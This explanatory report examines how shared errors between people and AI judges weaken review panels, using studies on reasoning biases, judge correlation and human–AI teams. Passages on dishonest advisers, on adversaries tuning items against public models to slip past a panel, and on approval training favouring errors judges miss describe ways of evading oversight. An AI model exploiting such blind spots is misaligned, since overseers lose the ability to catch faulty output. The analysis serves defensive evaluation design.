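| Valid | All flowers need water. Roses are flowers. So roses need water. | All birds can fly. Penguins are birds. So penguins can fly. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All flowers need water. Cats need water. So cats are flowers. |

Someone who goes only by logic will accept both valid arguments. Someone who goes only by belief will accept both arguments about roses, including the invalid one, and reject the valid one about penguins. Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues tested language models for this tendency in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022). They found that models, like people, are more likely to accept an invalid argument when its conclusion is believable.

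If both judges rely on whether they believe the conclusion, their errors will concentrate on invalid arguments with believable conclusions and valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Within these groups, the judges can still miss different arguments, because two equally strong biases can affect different cases, as in the example of names on job applications.

The early results may not apply to newer models. Koopman and Zuccon cite a 2023 study of other reasoning problems, in which earlier language models made human-like errors that largely disappeared in later, larger ones. But recent models still showed some of the human pattern on the soup question, so content may still influence their answers.

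### Treating significance as all or nothing

Professional training can create shared errors as well as prevent them. Researchers often summarise the evidence for a difference with a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if no real difference existed. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Many then treat a p-value just below 0.05 as proof of an effect and one just above it as proof of no effect.

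McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, tested language models on three questions that McShane and Gal had earlier put to researchers. In one, 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B. The question asks whether a new patient is more likely to recover on A. With no earlier evidence about the drugs, the probability that A is better is about:

1 − p/2

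This gives 97.55% for a p-value of 0.049 and 97.45% for 0.051, so the answer should be the same for both. In the earlier experiments, researchers were much more likely to answer correctly when the p-value was below 0.05. Statisticians showed a somewhat weaker version of the same pattern.

McShane and colleagues asked 12 ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude models each version of the question 100 times. On the question about a new patient, every ChatGPT model and most of the others gave the correct answer less often once the p-value rose above 0.05. Results were more mixed on the question about which drug to recommend. Several models did well, and when the p-value was above 0.05, researchers had also done better on this question than on the one about a new patient.

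The remaining question requires no statistical inference. One group of patients lived for 8.2 months on average and another for 7.5, and the task is to say which group lived longer. The p-value is irrelevant, but it affected the answers of both researchers and some models. Models did much better when each answer began with a reminder that it concerned only the people in the study. The reminder had made little difference to researchers, so the models' errors may have had a partly different cause. The models may have interpreted the question as being about patients in general.

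The models did no better, and arguably did worse, when the researchers added the American Statistical Association's advice against relying on a threshold. OpenAI's o3-mini, an early reasoning model, also changed its answers at 0.05 on both drug questions. In Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025), McShane speculates that newer and larger models may make this error because they imitate people more closely. The results are too uneven to establish that, since some models changed their answers in the unexpected direction at a second threshold, 0.10, and the smallest Claude model did better than larger ones on several versions.

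All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the error rates need measuring again. The study still gives good reason not to assume that an expert reviewer will catch a model's misreading of a p-value. A tester can give both judges the same set of results, with p-values just above 0.05 in half the cases and just below it in the others, and count how often both change their answer. Leaving out the p-value may not remove the problem, because ChatGPT 4o then objected that the summary did not mention significance.

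### Simple rules in grid puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. In the first two examples, the least common shape is also the one furthest to the right. People's most frequent wrong answer was to colour the rightmost shape red, following a simple rule that fits those two examples but not the third.

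In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) developed a way to infer such rules from wrong answers. For each puzzle, they began with a short program that solves it. For every wrong answer, a language model proposed up to 15 sets of changes to that program, each altering at most eight lines. The researchers ran the altered programs and kept those that reproduced the wrong answer, allowing a mismatch of up to two cells in larger grids. If changing "least common" to "rightmost" produces exactly what a person drew, that person may have used the rightmost rule.

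The method reproduced about half of the errors in answers from 1,387 people. It also reproduced 51% to 63% of the errors made by two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, the second tested at three levels of reasoning effort.

The programs behind the wrong answers were simpler than the correct ones. This might happen merely because altering a program tends to leave some of its lines unused, which the method then deletes. The researchers therefore ran the same procedure on correct answers. On the puzzles with programs written by people, the programs became 5.2% shorter for correct answers and 19.1% shorter for people's wrong answers, a difference of 13.9 percentage points. The models showed the same tendency, and it was stronger in those that solved fewer puzzles:

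| | Puzzles solved | Extra shortening of programs for wrong answers (points) | Errors from choosing the wrong attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 13.9 | 45.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 11.9 | 63.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 18.6 | 61.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 23.3 | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 29.3 | 42.6% |

The last column covers only errors that the method could reproduce. The most common error, for people and for both models, was choosing the wrong attribute. This means applying the right operation on the wrong basis, such as picking a shape by its position instead of by how common it is. The figures for people and models come from partly different sets of puzzles, so small differences between them mean little.

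People and models also settled for rules that fit only some of the examples. Such rules accounted for 20.9% of the human errors that the method reproduced, 20.2% of GPT-OSS-120B's at low effort and 40.0% of Qwen's. People's partial rules fitted the first examples more often than the last ones. People may have stopped checking early, or the puzzles' designers may have put simpler examples first. Among the models, only GPT-OSS-120B at high effort clearly showed the same pattern.

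The types of error are less certain than the wrong answers, because a language model assigned the types and more than one program could often explain the same answer. When LeGris and colleagues planted 148 errors of known types, the full procedure identified the right type at most 76% of the time. The method also can't add lines to a program, so it probably misses errors where a person or model made a rule too complicated.

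### The same kind of error on different puzzles

An error on a puzzle gives only a weak clue to whether a person or a model made it. LeGris and colleagues trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors using the altered programs. Given a human error and a model error from the same puzzle, a classifier would identify the human one 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the two model set-ups that solved more puzzles than people did, the classifiers did not do reliably better than guessing.

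Yet people and models tended to struggle with different puzzles. Across 400 puzzles, the correlation between people's success rates and those of each model set-up was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between one set-up and another. Three of the four set-ups are the same model at different levels of effort, which may explain the highest correlations, but even the lowest correlation between set-ups is well above those with people.

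The correlations with people would probably be somewhat higher with better measurements. Each model attempted each puzzle only ten times, which adds noise, and a model that solves most puzzles every time leaves little variation to compare. The study also doesn't measure how much people agree with each other. The correlations are still positive, so some puzzles are hard for both people and models.

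Two judges can make the same kind of error without tending to make it on the same items. Suppose a person and a model each fail 100 of 400 puzzles, always by choosing the wrong attribute. If their failures are independent, they will both fail on only 25. Their errors would look identical if sorted by type, but kappa would be 0, and the person would solve 75 of the 100 puzzles that the model missed. Judges can also fail on the same items for different reasons. Some of the separately written missile-defence programs failed on the same inputs because of unrelated mistakes.

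In the grid puzzles, a preference for simple rules may lead to different errors because people and models find different rules simple. LeGris and colleagues found some evidence of this. Extra arithmetic, such as doubling a number, appeared in about 5% of the programs that explained human errors and 10% to 16% of those that explained model errors. Skipping a single drawing or colouring step was more typical of human errors. By contrast, people and a model trained on their writing will mostly agree on which conclusions are believable. A shared tendency is therefore more likely to produce joint errors when it draws both judges to the same wrong answer on the same item.

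The tester should compare results item by item before sorting the errors by type, because sorting mainly helps in choosing a remedy. In the grid puzzles, only 1.7% of the human errors that the method reproduced came from a rule that fitted every example, compared with 3.0% for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort and 6.7% for Qwen. Testing the rule on all the examples would therefore have exposed nearly all of these errors, whether or not the reviewer was independent of the model. This works only if the solver states the rule precisely enough for someone else to apply it.

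## Working out what a mixed panel can catch

Few problems come with a rule that a reviewer can test on every example, so most reviews rely on several judges to catch one another's errors. How well this works depends on how much their errors overlap and how the panel combines their verdicts into one decision.

### How many independent judges a panel is worth

For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the effective number of judges (how many independent ones would be equally informative) is:

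effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula comes from survey statistics. If n judges err independently, the variance of their average error is 1/n of a single judge's. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is r, the errors cancel out less well, and the variance falls only to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of a single judge's. The effective number is the size of the independent panel that would have the same variance. It falls from n when r is 0 to 1 when r is 1, and it cannot exceed 1/r however many judges join.

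*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine language models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people served as the ground truth. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Adding more models like these could not raise that number above about 2.6.

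If the models had erred independently, a majority vote would have been correct about 94% of the time. It was correct 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%). Differences in item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained at most 14% of the gap on this set.

All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong answer, and these made up 9.1% of their unanimous verdicts. On the other 22, they split between the two wrong answers, so anyone comparing the verdicts would have noticed a problem.

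Kohli estimates that ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on tasks like this. That estimate is probably too high, because the human majority also supplied the answer key.

A second study found less correlation between the errors of weaker models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) created ten judges by prompting five small models in two ways each, then asked them which of two answers was better. The judges' average error correlation was 0.21, so the ten count as about 3.5 independent judges.

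The same study tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three leading models from different companies. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three count as only 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

A high effective number does not guarantee an accurate vote. Hossain and colleagues also combined six leading models with five small ones. This panel counts as 3.8 judges because the two groups shared few errors. But the small models' errors, though more independent, were also more frequent, so the panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of items, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

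### Models from different companies give the same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models to see how often two that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer. On one public set of four-option questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second set, mostly with ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

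Models from the same company agreed more. Pairs of accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and differed in design. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Adding a different type of model doesn't necessarily help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary LLM judges with Jev, a typed decision model. On the errors Jev made most confidently, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about half the time if their errors had been independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to an LLM judge raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the confidence threshold was chosen using the correct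 answers.

### What one person adds to nine models

Suppose a person joins Kohli's nine models with an equal vote. When correlations differ between pairs of judges, the effective number is the square of the panel's size divided by the sum of all the correlations, including each judge's correlation of 1 with itself. If the person's errors have a correlation of c with each model's, this gives:

effective number = 10² / (10 + 72 × 0.391 + 18c)

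Adding a person whose errors are unrelated to the models' (c = 0) raises the effective number from 2.18 to 2.62. If c is instead 0.39 for all nine models, about the figure for people and Sonnet in Shi and colleagues' supervision tasks, the effective number rises only to 2.21.

Equal votes also waste much of what an independent person knows. When c is 0, the best weighting gives the person about 31% of the total weight instead of 10%. This raises the effective number of judges to 3.18, one more than for the models alone.

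Suppose the nine models approve or reject 1,000 answers, of which 100 are faulty. Eighty of the faulty answers are easy to spot, and each model wrongly approves 10% of them. The other 20 are deceptive, and each model approves 75% of them. Within each group the models err independently, but across all the faulty answers the correlation between two models' errors is 0.38, close to what Kohli found. Each model also rejects 10% of the 900 sound answers, independently of the others.

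The person who joins the panel is as accurate as each model, approving 23% of the faulty answers and rejecting 10% of the sound ones. If the person's errors are uncorrelated with the models', the person approves 23% of both the deceptive and the easy faulty answers. If the errors are highly correlated, the person approves 75% of the deceptive ones and 10% of the easy ones, as the models do.

| Rule | Faulty answers approved, models only | With a person, low correlation | With a person, high correlation | Sound answers stopped, with a person |
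|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, ties rejected | 19 | 17 | 18 | 1 |
| Models vote, but the person can object | 19 | 4 | 14 | 91 |
| Any judge can object | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 586 |

Under majority vote, the person's vote changes the result only when five models approve and four reject. Most deceptive answers get more than five approvals from the models, and the person can't block these even if they spot the fault.

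Letting the person stop a decision makes much better use of an independent reviewer, but it also stops about 90 more sound answers. That is roughly six false alarms for each additional faulty answer caught when correlation is low, and about 19 when it is high.

If a single judge's objection is enough to stop an answer, almost no faulty answers get past the ten judges, but the panel also stops nearly two-thirds of the sound ones. Correlation helps here, because the panel stops fewer sound answers when the judges' false alarms fall on the same ones. If all ten judges objected to the same sound answers, the panel would stop only 90.

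The last row of the table probably understates how many faulty answers a real panel would approve. In the example, when the majority misses a faulty answer, all nine models miss it 8% of the time. In Kohli's data, when the majority got an item wrong, all nine got it wrong 18% of the time, which suggests that some items mislead every model.

An objection can send an answer to someone who checks it against a source or runs a test, rather than rejecting it outright. A false alarm then leads to an unnecessary check instead of the loss of a good answer. Whether the extra checking is worthwhile depends on how rare faulty answers are. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were faulty, the person in the example would still raise about 100 false alarms and would catch at most one or two faulty answers that the models had approved.

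### When honest advisers are wrong together

According to some arguments for panels, a panel is guaranteed to make a good decision as long as most of its advisers are honest, or even just one is. An honest adviser reports what it believes, but the guarantee holds only if those beliefs are also correct.

The best-known argument for majority voting is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as voters are added, approaching certainty. The members of Kohli's panel were each right more often than not, but their errors were not independent. Kohli also cites a later proof that correlated voters can do worse together than one of them would alone.

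Suppose seven of nine advisers are honest and the other two always vote for the wrong answer. The wrong answer needs only three honest votes to win. If each honest adviser errs independently on 10% of items, the panel will be wrong on 2.6% of items. If they all err on the same items, the panel will be wrong on 10%, the same as a single honest adviser.

The argument for a single honest adviser relies on the objection rule, under which one objection stops a plan. If the others approve a dangerous plan, the honest adviser can still block it. The argument fails when the honest adviser doesn't see the danger and approves the plan too. Adding more honest advisers helps only if they miss different dangers. If three advisers each miss 10% of dangers, all three will miss the same danger 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they share the same blind spot. A dishonest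 adviser can also abuse the rule by objecting to every plan.

The objection rule works only if, for every dangerous plan, at least one adviser notices the fault and says so. To establish that, the person running the panel needs evidence about what the honest advisers miss, not just a count of them.

### Random items and items someone has chosen

If a person and a model are both wrong on the same 5% of ordinary items, 50 errors in every 1,000 will get past them. That may be acceptable where each error does little harm. But an adversary who wants a harmful item approved needs only one of those 50, and if the adversary can tell which ones they are, the panel will fail every time.

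An adversary who can't tell in advance whether an attempt will fool the panel can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, 14 attempts give slightly better than even odds of at least one success, and 59 give a 95% chance. Cutting the joint error rate to 1% raises those numbers to 69 and 299. A more independent panel therefore makes an attack take more time and resources, but doesn't rule it out.

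An adversary can privately test items on publicly available models until one fools all of them. That item may also fool a model that wasn't used in the tests, as happened with images built to mislead many networks at once. Testing items on the human reviewer is much harder, so a reviewer who doesn't share the models' errors can be more useful against an adversary than the average error rate suggests. If the reviewer does share them, the adversary can prepare an attack on the reviewer by practising on the models.

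Training a model on approval can have a similar effect with no adversary involved, because it favours the errors that the judges miss.

A trial on random items can estimate the average loss but not the risk from an adversary. To estimate that risk, the tester has to ask someone to search for items that get past the whole panel, giving them the same access a real attacker would have, and record how many attempts it takes. A live system can then limit the number of attempts, check a source's later submissions more closely after rejecting one, and make it hard to predict who will review an item.

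### Evidence that people and models complement each other

People add information in several fields. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people and five image networks classify 4,800 distorted pictures. They then estimated the correlation between judges' underlying confidence in each label, which is different from the correlation between their errors. It was about 0.4 between a person and a network, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

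Combining one person's answer with one network's was often more accurate than using the same formula to combine answers from two people or two networks, even when one of the pair was less accurate than the other. This advantage held only when the two had fairly similar accuracy. Pairing a person with AlexNet, the weakest network, was not always better than pairing two people. The researchers calculate that even with no correlation between the two, a large enough gap in accuracy would remove the advantage.

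*Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022) asked 15,016 people to tell real videos from deepfakes (videos that a computer has manipulated or generated). People and the leading detection model were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. According to *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), people were right 66% of the time and the model 65%. In one part of the experiment, people could revise their answers after seeing the model's estimate. This raised their accuracy to 73%, although the model's wrong estimates often misled them.

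All these participants knew they were looking for fakes. *Diverse Misinformation* reports a separate survey in which people who had not been told to look for fakes were right only 51% of the time. In the more recent *Is this real?*, people did no better than chance at spotting fake images of faces, and an algorithm did far better, but people were better than an algorithm at spotting fake videos.

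The largest of these comparisons, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), used 2,133 written case descriptions and more than 40,000 sets of diagnoses from physicians. Five language models each listed up to five diagnoses for every case. The researchers combined the lists, giving more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses and more accurate sources.

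Adding one physician improved every model, although most of the models were more accurate than the average physician. When a model missed the correct diagnosis, an individual physician listed it 30–38% of the time, compared with 51% across all cases. Physicians therefore did worse on the cases the models missed, as the raters in Shi and colleagues' study did, but they still corrected many errors. Five physicians together listed 55–65% of the diagnoses that a model missed.

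The open-ended format helped because the terminology the researchers used includes more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong diagnoses tended to differ from each other while correct ones matched. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they ranked the same wrong diagnosis first less often than two wrong models did. A reviewer who can only approve or reject loses the advantage of the open-ended format.

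The benefit may be smaller in hospitals. An editorial board chose the cases partly for their teaching value, which probably left out many routine ones. Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement as an upper limit. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are well behind current ones.

### Why people gain less when they see the model's answer

Experiments in which people work with a model's output are much less encouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options.

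When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. In one experiment, people classified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the combination 69%.

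This is consistent with the findings on images and diagnosis. Steyvers and Zöller and their colleagues collected separate answers and combined them with a formula, but in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person saw the AI's output and then made the decision. People can have useful independent information and still fail to combine it well with the AI's.

A formula is no guarantee either. Those that Shi and colleagues tried did slightly worse, on average, than the better judge alone.

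Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that seeing an AI's predictions did not improve radiologists' accuracy on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. The 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without the predictions, and the ground truth was the combined opinion of five specialists.

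The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions, but they gave those predictions too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two as independent, although both came from the same X-ray.

The second mistake can roughly double a radiologist's estimate of the probability of disease. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, which is odds of 1 to 9. A shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by 4, making them 4 to 9, or a 31% probability. The AI's report is based on that shadow alone, so it should leave the probability at 31%. A radiologist who treats the report as new evidence multiplies by 4 again and gets odds of 16 to 9, or 64%. Any reviewer who becomes more confident because a model agrees can make this mistake if both have relied on the same cue.

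Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given these errors, most cases should go to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more cases would benefit from using both.

### Procedures for a mixed panel and the evidence for them

**People should record their verdicts before seeing the model's.** Otherwise the model's verdicts can sway theirs, as a biased hiring tool swayed reviewers. The recorded answers also show whether people and the model make mistakes on the same cases.

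The most successful tests of mixed panels have let a formula make the final decision. Letting people revise their answers after seeing the model's has had mixed results. There was a gain in the deepfake experiment, which used this method, but Agarwal and colleagues used it in one of their three designs and found no average benefit from AI across the whole study.

The reviewer should also state a level of confidence. On the most distorted pictures, Steyvers and colleagues' method was right 63.6% of the time when it used only the two judges' answers. Adding their confidence and a correction for their typical mistakes raised this to 74.8%. Most of the improvement came from the network's confidence, but a simple human rating of low, medium or high also helped.

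**One option is to give the reviewer different information.** The radiologists became more accurate when they could read the patient's history, which the AI never saw. This is direct evidence that extra information helps, though it doesn't show how much joint errors fell. Interviewed in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring proposes training AI to concentrate on information that people are not already using. This proposal would make the AI somewhat less accurate on its own but more useful as a second opinion.

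A reviewer needs enough time to open the source or run the test. None of these team studies varied the time limit to see whether people caught more of a model's errors when given longer. The radiologists had no explicit limit and still gained nothing on average from the AI, so time alone is unlikely to be enough.

Zöller and colleagues suggest asking a second expert only when the first physician disagrees with the models or is unsure. This saves money but misses confident errors that the physician and the models share. A random sample of unanimous verdicts should therefore be checked against something that doesn't depend on the panel's opinion, such as a laboratory result, a source document or a more thorough set of program tests. If 300 randomly chosen verdicts all prove correct, the error rate among unanimous verdicts is probably below 1%. A random sample gives little evidence about items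 that an adversary has chosen.

Hossain and colleagues used 100 checked examples to choose between a plain majority vote and rules that discount judges with shared errors. The method selected the plain majority vote on each of eight collections of factual claims, so they recommend the method as a safeguard, not as a replacement for voting. They did not test whether continuing audits reduce the errors that reach users.

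Reviewers can also use the results of an audit to learn when to trust the model. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected and found that only 10 of 74 gave participants feedback on whether their answers were right. Human–AI teams tended to do better in those studies, especially when the AI also explained its answers. Teams that got explanations but no feedback tended to do worse than the better of the human and the AI alone. No study in the collection varied only the feedback, so the evidence that feedback helps is tentative.

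**A change of model calls for a new measurement.** On the same 400 pairs of answers, Hossain and colleagues' five small models were right 66% of the time and counted as 2.8 independent judges, while the three leading models were right 92% of the time and counted as 1.4. An organisation that switched from the first panel to the second would make far fewer errors, but agreement among the models would be weaker evidence that an answer was right. Its human reviewers might also catch a larger or smaller share of the remaining errors than before. The old trial doesn't show which, so the organisation has to give the new model and the reviewers the same items again.
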